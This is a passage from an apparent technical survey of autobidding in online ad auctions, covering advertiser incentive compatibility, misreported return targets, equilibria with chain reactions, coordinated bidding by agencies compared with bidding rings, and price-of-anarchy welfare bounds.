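These examples depend partly on the items being indivisible. When the shop gets 40 sales, the rival has $2,910 of slack left, which it would spend on part of lot 1 if it could. A real campaign enters thousands of small auctions, so it matters whether the problem persists when every item is tiny.

### Many small slots

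Alimohammadi and colleagues therefore treat the slots as a continuum in which no single slot matters. With two advertisers, one number then describes the whole market.

Let $z$ be the shop's value for a slot divided by the rival's value for it. Suppose the shop bids $m_1$ times its value on every slot and the rival bids $m_2$ times its value. The shop wins the slots where $z$ is above the cutoff

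$$r = \frac{m_2}{m_1}$$

and the rival wins the rest. Let $f(z)$ be the density of the rival's value at each ratio, so that the shop's value at that ratio is $z f(z)$. Each advertiser pays the other's bid. If both spend exactly what their reported targets $T_1$ and $T_2$ allow, then

$$m_2 \int_r^\infty f(z)\,dz = T_1 \int_r^\infty z f(z)\,dz, \qquad m_1 \int_0^r z f(z)\,dz = T_2 \int_0^r f(z)\,dz.$$

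Let $W(r)$ be the average ratio among the slots the shop wins, and $L(r)$ the average among those it loses, both weighted by the rival's value. Dividing one equation by the other gives

$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{r}{W(r)\,L(r)}.$$

The shop wants a low cutoff so that it wins more. Reporting a higher target lowers the cutoff only if the right-hand side falls as $r$ rises. Both averages rise with $r$, since the slots at the cutoff move from one side to the other. If many slots have ratios near $r$, the averages rise quickly and the right-hand side falls. If few do, the averages barely move and the right-hand side rises with $r$, so reporting a higher target raises the cutoff.

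This happens because the shop spends up to its target. If a looser target brings almost no extra slots within reach, the shop can do that only by paying more for the slots it already wins. The rival's bids set those prices, so they must be higher in the new equilibrium, and the higher bids win the rival some of the shop's slots.

The following invented market shows the effect. The rival values every slot at $1 and reports its true target. The shop's values are spread evenly from $0.40 to $1.80, already rescaled so that its true target is 1. The equation becomes

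$$T_1 = \frac{4r}{(r+0.4)(r+1.8)}.$$

| Shop wins slots it values above | Share of slots the shop wins | Reported target at which this is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 93% | 0.966 |
| $0.60 | 86% | 1 |
| $0.85 | 68% | 1.026 |
| $1.20 | 43% | 1 |
| $1.44 | 26% | 0.966 |

With the true target, the shop wins 86% of the slots in one equilibrium and 43% in another. In a third, it bids so high that it wins every slot. If it reports a target 3.4% too low, its share rises from 86% to 93% in the first equilibrium but falls from 43% to 26% in the second, so whether the false report helps depends on which equilibrium the market is in.

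Whether to report the true target also depends on how the market moves from one equilibrium to the next. Under the usual adjustment rule, the 86% equilibrium is unstable. If the shop's bids drift slightly too low, the rival's prices fall, the rival uses the slack to bid more, and the market moves to the 43% equilibrium. Cutting the reported target causes the same drift. The shop's autobidder has then overspent, so it lowers its bids, and the shop ends up with 26% of the slots. It would reach 93% only if both autobidders jumped straight to the new equilibrium. At the 43% equilibrium, which is stable, reporting the true target is better than reporting a lower one.

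Alimohammadi and colleagues construct their own market in which the equation is not monotone, and note that there is always another equilibrium in which the reported constraint has the expected effect. They don't study which equilibrium the autobidders would reach.

### Other auctions have the same problem

Changing to a first-price auction doesn't help if autobidders can set each bid freely. Such an autobidder wins a slot most cheaply by bidding just above the highest rival bid. It therefore pays what it would have paid in a second-price auction, and it wants the same slots, those whose price is low enough relative to their value. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that with many tiny slots the two auctions give the same winners and payments, so the first-price auction is not AIC either. (It becomes AIC if each autobidder has to use a single multiplier, a rule that the section on auction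 design takes up.)

They also show that no auction is AIC if it is truthful for profit-maximising bidders, always sells the slot, treats bidders symmetrically and gives the same result when all bids rise by the same factor. This holds even if the auction picks the winner partly at random.

The proof assumes that an AIC auction exists and derives a contradiction. With two bidders, the chance of winning can depend only on the ratio $b$ of one bid to the other. For the true report to be best in every market, the payment must be proportional to $b + 1$. By the standard relation between payments and winning chances in truthful auctions, the chance of winning must then be $c \log b + d$ for some constants $c$ and $d$. This is negative when $b$ is small enough, so no such auction exists.

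### When the true target is safe

These are results about the worst case, and Alimohammadi and colleagues think that the markets in which false reports pay are unusual. For two advertisers, they give a sufficient condition for AIC, namely that the hazard rate

$$\frac{f(r)}{\int_r^\infty f(z)\,dz}$$

never falls as $r$ rises. It compares the value at stake right at the cutoff with all the value that the shop wins above it. Roughly, the condition rules out markets where contested slots become scarce around some ratio while plenty of value remains beyond it.

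A second condition is easier to interpret. Suppose the slots are ordered by $z$, from those the rival wants relatively more to those the shop wants relatively more. The condition holds if the rival's values never fall along this order and $z$ rises at a constant or slowing rate. The slots the shop wants most are then also valuable to the rival. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertisers have less reason to misreport when competition is intense for every slot.

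They state both conditions for return targets as well as budgets, but their proof uses only the budget equation,

$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = \frac{r\int_r^\infty f(z)\,dz}{\int_0^r z f(z)\,dz},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the reported budgets. The conditions are not enough for return targets. The invented market above meets both of them, because the rival's value is constant and the shop's values are evenly spread, yet the shop can gain in one of its equilibria by reporting a lower target. If the two advertisers had budgets instead, a larger reported budget would always win the shop more slots in that market.

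This fits another of their results, that in any two-advertiser market where misreporting a budget is profitable, misreporting a target is too. Because return targets are the harder case, it is safer to solve the equation and check directly whether the cutoff falls as the reported target rises, as Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest for markets outside their conditions. In the invented market, it falls only in equilibria where the cutoff is above about $0.85.

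None of these conditions covers more than two advertisers. Crowded auctions are probably safer, for the same reason that they make it harder to manipulate a rival, but a larger market also allows chains of reactions that can't happen with only two advertisers.

### A chain reaction

Li and Tang found such a chain in a randomly generated market with five bidders and ten goods. Their evidence is stronger than the earlier examples in one respect, because they simulated the whole transition from the old equilibrium instead of comparing two equilibria. A bidder they call Orange wins only part of good 8, which it shares with a bidder called Green, and then cuts its tCPA by 5%.

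1. Orange is now overspending, so it lowers its multiplier.
2. Green doesn't want all of good 8, because buying the rest would break its own constraint. It lowers its multiplier too, and so does Purple, which ties with Green on good 7.
3. These three set some of Blue's prices. Blue now pays less and uses the slack to raise its multiplier.
4. Blue sets some of the prices that Purple and Green pay, so both have to give something up. Purple gives up its share of good 7 to Green.
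5. Green now has more of good 7, at a price above its value. To make up for this, it leaves more of good 8 to Orange.
6. Blue eventually takes part of good 7 from Green, and Green takes back some of good 8. Orange still ends up with more of good 8 than it started with.

Orange gains the extra share without outbidding anyone. Its lower bids leave Blue with more to spend, so Blue bids higher, which hurts Green, Orange's direct competitor. No advertiser could have planned this without knowing every bidder's values. Li and Tang write that such cases are not hard to find in both synthetic and realistic data, but are not frequent.

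They also looked for the effect in data from a large ad platform, with 85,596 bidders and about 3.1 million goods. They took 60 bidders of different sizes and raised or lowered their tCPAs by 2% or 4%, one bidder at a time. At least one bidder won more value with a target 2% lower. More strikingly, a 4% change in the target changed the value won by more than 15% for a quarter of the bidders, and the largest changes were a gain of 45% and a loss of 46%.

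An advertiser in such a market might gain from a lower target, but lowering it is usually a bad bet. Because of this sensitivity, an advertiser could also cut its target, see its sales rise, and wrongly credit the cut for a change that someone else caused.

### Comparing worst cases with worst cases

When a market has several equilibria, AIC requires the worst outcome of the true report to be at least as good as the best outcome of any false one, as Liaw and Zhu (2025) point out in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*. In the invented market, the true target fails because its worst outcome is 43% of the slots, while the false target's best outcome is 100%. But if 0.966 were the true target, it would fail against 1 in the same way, because its worst outcome is 26%, so AIC can't rank the two reports.

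Liaw and Zhu propose two alternatives. An auction is risk-averse AIC if the worst equilibrium under the true target is at least as good for the advertiser as the worst equilibrium under any lower target. It is optimistic AIC if the same holds for the best equilibria. They consider only lower targets because a higher one might violate the advertiser's true constraint.

The examples above pass both tests. In the three-lot market, both reports have the same worst outcome, no sales, and the same best outcome, 70. In the invented market, the false report lowers the worst outcome from 43% to 26%, and the best is 100% under either report.

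Liaw and Zhu prove that the second-price auction always passes both tests for advertisers with return targets, provided that autobidders can bid any amount at or above their value on each item. For the risk-averse version, they start from the advertiser's worst equilibrium under the true target and build an equilibrium under the lower one that is no better for the advertiser. On every item that the advertiser lost, the old winner now bids infinity. On every item that it won, the bidder with the highest value under the lower target bids infinity and everyone else bids exactly their value. The advertiser then wins only items it won before, no bidder can win anything more, and nobody pays more than their value for an item that the advertiser originally won.

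A sensibly designed autobidder wouldn't make these bids, though, and one with a single multiplier couldn't, because it can't bid infinity on one item and exactly its value on another. The result is harder to prove when bids must be uniform, and Liaw and Zhu prove that case only for two advertisers.

They order the items by the ratio between the two advertisers' values, so that the first advertiser always wins some number of items from the top of the list. Suppose it wins five items under its true target, but winning five at current prices would break its lower target. The inequality that makes five items too expensive also stops it from expanding from four to five. Working down from five therefore leads to a number of items at which it neither overspends nor can buy more. Most of the full proof deals with the other advertiser adjusting as well. The question is open for more than two advertisers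 with uniform bids.

The two tests are of little use for budgets. An autobidder with a budget may bid below value, so there is always an equilibrium in which one bidder bids infinity on everything and the others bid zero. Whatever budget an advertiser reports, its best outcome is therefore to win everything and its worst is to win nothing.

These results are a decent argument for an advertiser to report its true return target when it doesn't know which equilibrium it will get. Reporting a lower target improves neither the worst case nor the best. It can improve a case in between, as when sales rise from 40 to 70, but the advertiser would have to know that the market was in that state and would move to the better one.

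### Reporting a value to a learning program

Some bidding programs ask for a value instead of a target and try to maximise the user's profit by learning from past auctions. Reporting the true value to these programs is also not always best in a second-price auction, as in the earlier example from *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents*.

The paper proves a result for multiplicative weights, a common learning method that shifts probability towards bids that would have done well in the past. With values of 1 and 0.5, the higher bidder's program ends up spreading its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1, while the lower bidder's losing bids stay scattered between 0 and 0.5, as before. The average price is about 0.27, little more than half of the 0.5 that truthful bidding would produce. A user whose true value lies between 0.27 and 0.5 can therefore profit by pretending to be the higher bidder.

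This result depends on how the programs learn. If they all first spend a long time trying bids at random, the losing program learns that bidding its full value is best, and prices return to their level under truthful bidding. In first-price auctions with two such programs, users do best by reporting their true values.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) generalise the idea in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. They call the choice of what to tell one's program a "meta-game", and call it manipulation-free if no user gains by misreporting when everyone else reports truthfully. This fails in their example of two firms that produce the same good, where each firm tells a program its production cost and the programs choose quantities. If one firm understates its cost, its program produces too much. That alone would lower its profit, but the other firm's program responds by producing less, and the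 first firm's profit rises by 12.5%. If both firms understate their costs, each makes 28% less profit than if both had told the truth.

A false report in these cases works as a commitment. The user can't bargain with the other program but can make its own program behave in a way the other has to adapt to. An advertiser that tightens its tCPA also makes a commitment, but to less aggressive bidding.

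Learning programs that can pay each other are a more serious threat to the seller. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that the truthful outcome of a second-price auction is then unstable, because the strongest bidder gains by paying the others to bid low. The seller's revenue can fall to zero.

### Choosing a target to maximise profit

So far the advertiser with a target has been a value maximiser whose target is a real limit. A utility maximiser can also use a target-based autobidder, but that advertiser's "true" target is not the value of a sale.

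Suppose a sale is worth $50 to an advertiser, and 10 sales are available for each dollar of price, starting at zero. The advertiser wants every sale that costs less than $50, which is 500 sales at an average price of $25. It should therefore enter a tCPA of $25, and its autobidder will bid $50 per sale, for a profit of $12,500. If it entered $50, the autobidder would keep buying until the average price reached $50, so the advertiser would pay up to $100 for a sale and make no profit. *Auctions without commitment in the auto-bidding world* (Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) proves more generally that when the seller sticks to its announced rules, the best target makes the autobidder bid the advertiser's value and gives the same result as bidding that value directly.

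This advertiser bids its value of $50, but because its target is $25, it seems to its rivals to overbid by a factor of two.

If both methods give the same result, the advertiser has no reason to prefer a target. Mehta and Perlroth find a reason when the seller can raise its reserve price after seeing the bids. A seller that sees a direct bid of $50 can set the reserve at $50 and take the whole profit. Knowing this, the advertiser would bid only $25. The seller would then set the reserve at $25, and the advertiser would buy 250 sales for a profit of $6,250.

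With a target of $25, a higher reserve lowers the seller's revenue. The advertiser pays $25 per sale on average whatever the reserve, so revenue depends only on how many sales the advertiser buys. A reserve of $20 raises the price of the cheap sales, which leaves less slack for expensive ones. The autobidder then buys 400 sales instead of 500, and revenue drops from $12,500 to $10,000. The seller does best with a reserve of zero, and the seller and the advertiser each earn twice as much as with direct bids.

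This comparison assumes a single buyer. With several buyers, Mehta and Perlroth find that a profit-maximising advertiser still prefers the target if it believes the seller may change the reserve separately for each slot and bidder. They note that audits and repeated dealings make such changes less likely in practice. An advertiser that trusts the seller gains nothing from the target format, and one that sets its target from past average prices has to reset it whenever rivals' bids change.

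Some advertisers have no true setting to report. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023), advertisers may value each extra click less than the last, or mind spending each extra dollar more than the last, but the autobidder accepts only a budget and a maximum bid. So each advertiser picks the settings that work best against everyone else's.

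In one of their examples, two advertisers in a first-price auction compete for one type of slot and set only budgets, so they split the slots in proportion to their budgets. Against a rival with a budget of $1, a budget of $9 wins 90% of the slots and a budget of $99 wins 99%. How much to enter depends on what the extra 9% of slots is worth and on what the rival enters. The authors show that such a game can have several stable outcomes, or no stable outcome in which every advertiser sticks to one setting.

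## When one agent bids for several overbidding advertisers

In the balanced equilibrium of the market with values of $2 and $1, overbidding moves $2 from the two autobidders to the seller without changing who wins. A single agent bidding for both could keep that money by entering only one bid per good.

Many agents bid for several competing advertisers. A marketing agency may have several clients that want the same slot, and a large retailer may run many campaigns that do. The platform may already prevent some of this competition, as Google states that keywords from the same account don't compete with each other in the auction.

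Guan and colleagues model a group of $N$ value maximisers, each with a return-on-spend target of 1, in a series of $T$ second-price auctions. In each auction, every member draws a value independently from the same distribution. An outside bid $d$, drawn from a second distribution, represents either the highest bid from outside the group or a reserve price. Every member uses the same bidding program, which never bids below the member's value.

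Under independent bidding, each member enters its program's bid. Under coordinated bidding, only the member with the highest value does, and the rest bid zero. A member's utility is also its slack, so a member that gains utility meets its target by a wider margin.

### What the members lose to each other

Truthful bidding by the whole group is a useful benchmark, although value maximisers wouldn't stick to it. Take one auction and one member with value $v_i$. Let $d_i$ be the highest bid against it when all the members overbid, and $e_i$ the highest bid against it when they all bid truthfully. The outside bid is the same in both cases. Then

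$$u_i^{\text{independent}} \;\le\; \max(v_i - d_i,\,0) \;\le\; \max(v_i - e_i,\,0) \;=\; u_i^{\text{truthful}}.$$

The first inequality is Vickrey's result, since a truthful bid earns $\max(v_i - d_i, 0)$ against a fixed $d_i$. The second holds because the other members' overbids are at least as high as their values, so $e_i \le d_i$. Summing over the auctions shows that every member has at least as much utility when all bid truthfully as when all overbid, for every sequence of values and outside bids.

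Guan and colleagues state this as a lemma and justify it in one sentence, citing the dominance of truthful bidding. Dominance gives only the first inequality, because it compares one advertiser's bids while rivals' bids stay fixed, and here the other members' bids change too. The second inequality needs the assumption that nobody underbids. Suppose the shoe shop values a slot at $2 and a fellow member values it at $3 but bids $1. The shop wins and gains $1, but it would gain nothing if both bid truthfully. The main theorem still holds because it covers only programs that bid at least the value, but the argument doesn't extend to members whose budgets force them to bid below their values.

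### When coordination beats truthful bidding

Coordination changes the result for the top member only, since the others lose under truthful bidding as well. Let $v_{(N)}$ be the highest value in the group and $v_{(N-1)}$ the second highest. If the outside bid is below $v_{(N-1)}$, the top member now pays $d$ instead of $v_{(N-1)}$ and saves the difference. If the outside bid is above $v_{(N)}$, a truthful member would lose, but an overbidding one may win and pay $d - v_{(N)}$ too much. In the worst case it always wins, so the average gain to the group is at least

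$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[(v_{(N-1)} - d)^+ - (d - v_{(N)})^+\big],$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each member has the highest value in one auction out of $N$. If $\Delta \ge 0$, coordination therefore raises each member's expected utility over $T$ auctions by at least $T\Delta/N$ compared with truthful bidding, and by at least as much compared with independent overbidding.

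When members' values and the outside bid are all spread evenly between $0 and $1, the formula works out to

$$\Delta = \frac{N-2}{2(N+2)}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is zero for two members and 1/6 for four. The four-member case is one of Guan and colleagues' examples. In their other example, three members face outside bids that average $0.60, and $\Delta$ is only 1/40. With enough members, $\Delta$ is always non-negative, because the top two values both approach the maximum.

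Guan and colleagues prove that if $\Delta$ is negative, some overbidding program does worse under coordination. Their program bids its value until it has bid zero in some auction, and from then on bids the maximum. Members bidding independently never bid zero, so they stay truthful. Under coordination, each member soon has to bid zero, and afterwards it wins at any price whenever it has the highest value. Removing one member from the three-member example gives $\Delta \approx -0.057$, and the program then does worse under coordination from the third auction on.

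No real autobidder works like this. Coordination hurts this program because it already bids perfectly on its own, whereas ordinary autobidders are already losing money to each other. A negative $\Delta$ removes the guarantee but doesn't show that coordination would hurt ordinary autobidders.

### Total value

The extra slack doesn't come with lower total value for the group when its members use mirror-descent programs such as Feng and colleagues'. Guan and colleagues prove that, for such members, the group's average total value as $T$ grows is at least as high under coordination as under independent bidding, whatever the sign of $\Delta$.

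The proof treats the coordinated group as one bidder that has the value $v_{(N)}$ and faces only the outside bid. The members' multipliers drift towards the best one for that bidder. For the independent case, the proof uses an imaginary bidder that enters the group's highest bid in every auction, also with value $v_{(N)}$ and facing only the outside bid. It wins whenever a member would have won, gets at least as much value and pays no more. The members roughly meet their targets, so the imaginary bidder does too. But no bidder that meets the target can get more value than the best multiplier gives, and the coordinated group reaches that multiplier.

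If the top member's value is higher than the outside bid on average, the group can afford every slot. The programs keep gaining slack, their multipliers rise without limit, and the group wins everything, so no other way of coordinating could get more value. Guan and colleagues prove this for $\Delta \ge 0$, but the key step of the proof requires only that the top value be higher on average. The two-member market above meets this condition, with an average top value of $0.67 against outside bids of $0.60, even though its $\Delta$ is negative.

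### Members who are not alike

When members' values come from different distributions, the guarantees apply to the group and no longer to each member. Total utility still rises by at least $T\Delta$. Total value rises if every member would gain on average from winning at the outside bid in the auctions where it has the highest value.

An individual member can still lose sales. In the one-sided equilibrium of the two-good market, bidder 1 wins both goods, worth $3 to it. Coordination would give each good to the bidder that values it most. Total value would rise from $3 to $4, but bidder 1's value would fall to $2, so it would have no reason to sign up.

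Guan and colleagues suggest that members could share the extra utility afterwards. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets*, consider such payments unrealistic, because advertisers mainly want impressions and are not making a financial investment. They study utility maximisers with budgets, who bid below their values. They prove that a group always has a best strategy in which at most one member bids at a time, but choosing that member is difficult.

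Picking the member with the highest budget-adjusted bid to represent the group benefits everyone if members have the same budgets and value distributions. Otherwise strong members can gain at the expense of weak ones. Chen and colleagues therefore have the agent keep two multipliers per member. The first tracks how the member would bid if the group still competed internally, and the agent uses it to choose who represents the group. The second sets the actual bid. In a long campaign, every member then does at least as well as it would alone. Nobody has an equivalent rule for value maximisers with return targets, and Guan and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

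### The simulations

Guan and colleagues simulated each of eight markets 100 times, using Feng and colleagues' learning rule and between 4,000 and 20,000 auctions per run. The market with four members and evenly spread values is the easiest to check, because simple formulas give the truthful benchmark. Amounts are in cents per auction, and the single outside bidder bids its value.

| | Members' value | Members' payments | Members' slack | Seller's revenue |
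|---|---|---|---|---|
| All truthful (calculated) | 66.7 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| Independent autobidders (simulated) | 77.4 | 85.1 | −7.7 | 85.1 or more |
| Coordinated autobidders (simulated) | 80.0 | 49.8 | 30.2 | About 50 |

Coordination improves the group's slack by 37.9 cents per auction. Of that, 21 cents recovers what the members were losing relative to truthful bidding, and the remaining 16.9 cents is close to the 16.7 cents that $\Delta$ predicts. The independent autobidders win more than truthful bidders would, because overbidding takes slots from the outside bidder, but they overspend their targets by about 10% of the value they win.

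Under the learning rule, these amounts of slack give a final multiplier of about 1.3 for the independent members and about 120 for the coordinated ones. The outside bid never exceeds $1, so the coordinated group almost never loses.

In the other five synthetic markets, coordination also raised slack and value, but the gain in value was at most about 5%. In three of these markets, members had different value distributions, and individual members didn't always win more.

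The two remaining tests use prices from iPinYou, a Chinese ad-buying company that released 2.5 million auction records from five advertisers. The gains were much larger. With four members, total value rose from 0.620 to 0.928 per auction and slack from −0.040 to 0.155, on a scale where the highest price is 1. With five members, value rose from 0.608 to 0.958.

These tests are only partly realistic. The records contain winning prices but not bidders' identities, so the researchers drew each member's value at random from the pool of prices. They drew the outside bid from the same pool and multiplied it by a random factor between 1 and 2. The outside bidder therefore often beats members who bid independently, which leaves more value for coordination to recover. The tests confirm that the method handles a realistic spread of prices, but they don't measure what a real agency would gain.

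### What the seller and outside bidders lose

Once the coordinated group wins every slot, the seller receives exactly the outside bid. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the highest and second-highest bids that the members would make independently. The seller's average loss per auction is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(b_2 - d)^+ - (d - b_1)^+\big].$$

This has the same form as $\Delta$, with bids in place of values. Because the members overbid, the loss is at least $\Delta$. In the four-member market, it is at least 35 cents on revenue of 85 cents or more. Members' payments fell by 22% to 77% across the six synthetic markets. In the iPinYou tests they rose, from 0.66 to 0.77 with four members, because the group bought many slots that the outside bidder used to win. The published totals omit what the outside bidder paid, so the seller's overall result in those tests is unclear.

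The outside bidder does badly in either case. In the four-member market, it would win a fifth of the slots and gain an average of 3.3 cents per auction if everyone bid truthfully, but it wins almost nothing against the coordinated group. If it is a utility maximiser, it should still bid its value, because no other bid would do better against a multiplier of 120. Its bid also sets the price the group pays. Guan and colleagues assume that outside bids don't react to the group, and they leave autobidding outsiders for later work.

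### Older bidding rings

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with each other. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) analyses rings of utility maximisers, in which only the member with the highest value bids seriously. The ring's expected gain equals the seller's loss. This gain is the first term of $\Delta$, because that member bids its value and never overpays.

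In the four-member market, such a ring would pay 33.3 cents per auction for 66.7 cents of value. The seller would receive 46.7 cents, slightly less than from the coordinated autobidders. The outside bidder would win the same slots at the same prices as if everyone bid truthfully, whereas value maximisers spend part of their savings on outbidding it.

Graham and Marshall's ring must also find out which member has the highest value. An outside organiser pays each member a fixed sum in advance and collects sealed reports. The member with the highest report bids in the auction, and if it wins, it pays the organiser enough to bring its total cost up to the second-highest of all reports and bids. Reporting the true value is then a dominant strategy, for the same reason as in a second-price auction. An agent running everyone's autobidder already has the platform's predictions and the advertisers'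 targets, so it doesn't need to collect reports, although advertisers could still enter false targets.

Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, explain why members of a bidding ring keep their agreement in a second-price auction. A member that breaks it faces the same top bids as it would without a ring, so it gains nothing. In a first-price auction, the member chosen to win must lower its bid to profit from the ring, so another member can win by bidding slightly more.

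Value maximisers weaken this protection, because a member with spare slack may be willing to pay more than a slot is worth. The agent prevents this by controlling every bid. Even without that control, the chosen member's high multiplier would deter the others. That member bids 120 times its value, so outbidding it once on a typical slot would cost about $96, nearly a third of the slack each member had built up over 4,000 auctions.

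Sellers can respond with reserve prices. Graham and Marshall prove that the best reserve rises with the size of the ring. With evenly spread values and no outside bidder, the best reserve is 50 cents against four separate bidders and about 67 cents against a ring of all four. Sellers can raise prices more easily on coordinated autobidders, because these care only about the average price. In the four-member market, a reserve of 77 cents would raise the average price to about 80 cents, and the group would still buy every slot. To set such a reserve, the seller would need to know that the group existed and roughly what its members' values were.

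The best evidence from real markets covers agencies in general, whatever their clients' goals. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From mad men to maths men*, used data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to study how bidding became concentrated among a few intermediaries. They estimate that the average rise in concentration from mergers and acquisitions among intermediaries lowered the platform's revenue by about 11%. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, this estimate does not account for what platforms might do to recover the money, such as offering bidding tools directly to advertisers so they can bypass intermediaries.

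## What overbidding does to welfare and revenue

Autobidders that compete instead of coordinating push prices up, and they sometimes win items that another bidder values more. The benchmark for both effects is a market in which everyone bids their value. Each item then goes to the bidder that values it most, which maximizes total value, and the seller receives the second-highest value for each item. Without budgets, liquid welfare is the total (rescaled) value that bidders win.

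Overbidding can reduce welfare only when bidders use different multipliers, because items can then go to bidders who value them less. For example, a bidder with a multiplier of 3 beats a truthful bidder on every item it values at more than a third of the truthful bidder's value. If every bidder used a multiplier of 3, the ranking of bids would match the ranking of values, and only prices would change.

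The usual measure of welfare loss is the price of anarchy, the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means no welfare is lost, and a value of 2 means up to half may be lost.

### Why at least half of the welfare survives

Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta proved in 2019 that the price of anarchy of second-price auctions with autobidders is at most 2. The proof here follows *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026).

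Take any item and call the bidder that values it most its rightful winner. Let $v^*$ be that bidder's value. There are two cases:

- The rightful winner gets the item, which adds $v^*$ to welfare.
- Another bidder gets it and pays at least the rightful winner's bid. An RoS autobidder without a binding budget never bids below its value, so the price is at least $v^*$, which goes into revenue.

In both cases, the item adds at least $v^*$ to the sum of welfare and revenue. If bidders share an item, the same argument applies to each share. Adding up all the items gives

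$$W + R \;\ge\; W^*,$$

where $W$ is welfare in the equilibrium, $R$ is revenue and $W^*$ is the best possible welfare. Every autobidder's payments are at most the value it wins, so $R \le W$. Therefore $2W \ge W^*$.

The proof uses only two facts, that no bidder bids below value and that no bidder pays more in total than its items are worth. It doesn't assume that each multiplier is the best available, so the bound also applies, on average over time, to multipliers that keep changing, provided that the autobidders meet their targets over that time. Anagnostides and colleagues cite a 2023 result of this kind by Gaitonde and co-authors, in which autobidders that all adjust their bids by a gradient method achieve at least half of the best liquid welfare, whether or not their bids settle.

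The inequality can also be written as $W \ge W^* - R$, so the lost welfare is at most the seller's revenue. An equilibrium with almost no revenue must therefore be almost perfectly efficient, and half of the welfare can be lost only if revenue is about half of $W^*$.

### A market that loses half

An example with two items shows that the bound can't be improved. Bidder 1 values them at $1 and a tiny amount $\epsilon$, and bidder 2 values them at $0 and $1. In the table, $\epsilon$ is one cent.

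| | Everyone truthful | Bidder 1 autobids |
|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1's multiplier | 1 | Above 100 |
| Bidder 2's multiplier | 1 | 1 |
| Item 1 | Bidder 1 pays $0 | Bidder 1 pays $0 |
| Item 2 | Bidder 2 pays $0.01 | Bidder 1 pays $1 |
| Welfare | $2 | $1.01 |
| Revenue | $0.01 | $1 |

Bidder 1 gets the first item for nothing and uses the slack in its return-on-spend target to buy an item that is almost worthless to it. Welfare falls from $2$ to $1+\epsilon$ and revenue rises from $\epsilon$ to $1$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the ratio of the best possible welfare to actual welfare approaches 2.

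Bidder 2's multiplier is 1, so it could be a utility maximiser bidding truthfully, yet it loses the only item it wants. A single overbidder is therefore enough to cause the largest possible loss.

Choosing a different equilibrium wouldn't help either, because bidder 1 wins both items in every equilibrium. It can afford up to $1.01 for the second item, while bidder 2 can afford only $1. In the symmetric market with values of $2 and $1, by contrast, the balanced equilibrium loses nothing. *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding* (Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth, 2022) uses the same pattern, in which a bidder gets one item cheaply enough to afford another it doesn't want, to show that changing the pricing rule alone cannot improve the guarantee.

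When the wrong bidder wins an item, the welfare lost is $v^*$ minus the winner's value. The winner pays at least $v^*$, so the loss is no more than its overspend on that item. It has to cover that overspend with slack from items it wins for less than its value, and these can only be items it should have won. Total welfare lost is therefore at most the total slack on correctly awarded items, so a large loss requires a lot of slack, as the example shows.

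Close competition leaves little of that slack. Suppose the second-highest value for every item is at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the highest. Rivals bid at least their values, so slack is at most $1-\gamma$ of the value of the correctly awarded items. The loss also can't exceed the value of the misallocated items. Taking the worst split between the two groups gives

$$W \;\ge\; \frac{W^*}{2-\gamma}.$$

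With runners-up at 80% of the top value, at least 83% of the welfare survives, and at 95% at least 95% does.

Moderate multipliers limit the loss too. If nobody bids more than $k$ times its value, a bidder can only take an item that it values at $v^*/k$ or more. The same kind of calculation then gives

$$W \;\ge\; \frac{k}{2k-1}\,W^*.$$

At least 81% of the welfare remains if $k$ is 1.3, 67% if it is 2, and 60% if it is 3. The bound approaches one half only for very large multipliers like bidder 1's.

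### Mixed markets, budgets and pages with several ads

Real markets contain both kinds of bidder. Balseiro, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World*, prove that the guarantee of one half still holds when utility maximisers, value maximisers and bidders in between compete for the same items, even if the seller doesn't know which is which. The guarantee holds even out of equilibrium, as long as each bidder pays at most the value it wins and no bidder uses bids when an alternative would always do at least as well and sometimes better.

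Adding utility maximisers to a second-price auction with autobidders does not worsen the worst-case welfare loss. A utility maximiser bids exactly its value and never pays more than that, so it meets both conditions of the two-case proof. In a first-price auction, utility maximisers bid below value, and the worst-case ratio in mixed markets is slightly higher, at about 2.188, according to *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022).

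Budgets also make some bidders bid below value, but the bound still holds for liquid welfare. A bidder that spends its whole budget contributes as much to liquid welfare as it can. The other bidders still bid at least their values, and the two-case argument covers the items that they should have won. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the original 2019 theorem already covered budgets and more general constraints.

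Many auctions sell several positions on a page at once. Suppose three positions bring 100, 70 and 50 clicks. The proof treats the page as three overlapping blocks: a place in the top three brings 50 clicks, a place in the top two brings another 20, and first place brings another 30. For each block, it compares the ads that are there with the ads that belong there.

Online shops complicate this because one retailer can fill several positions with different products. Dütting and colleagues study this case for the generalised second-price and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions, where an advertiser's price depends on other advertisers' bids. If a retailer's second-best product displaced its own best product, the displaced bid wouldn't raise the retailer's price, and the argument would fail.

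A single multiplier rules this out. It ranks a retailer's own products by value, as the best allocation does, so apart from ties the retailer can't have one product wrongly inside a block and another wrongly outside it. The displaced products always belong to other retailers, whose bids do set the price. The price of anarchy is again exactly 2 in both auctions.

In their worst case, a page has ten equally good positions. One retailer has a product worth $10 and nine others worth a cent each, and its rival has ten products worth $1 each. If the first retailer multiplies its bids by just over 100, it wins all ten positions and pays $10 for $10.09 of value. The best page would show its $10 product and nine of the rival's, worth $19 in total.

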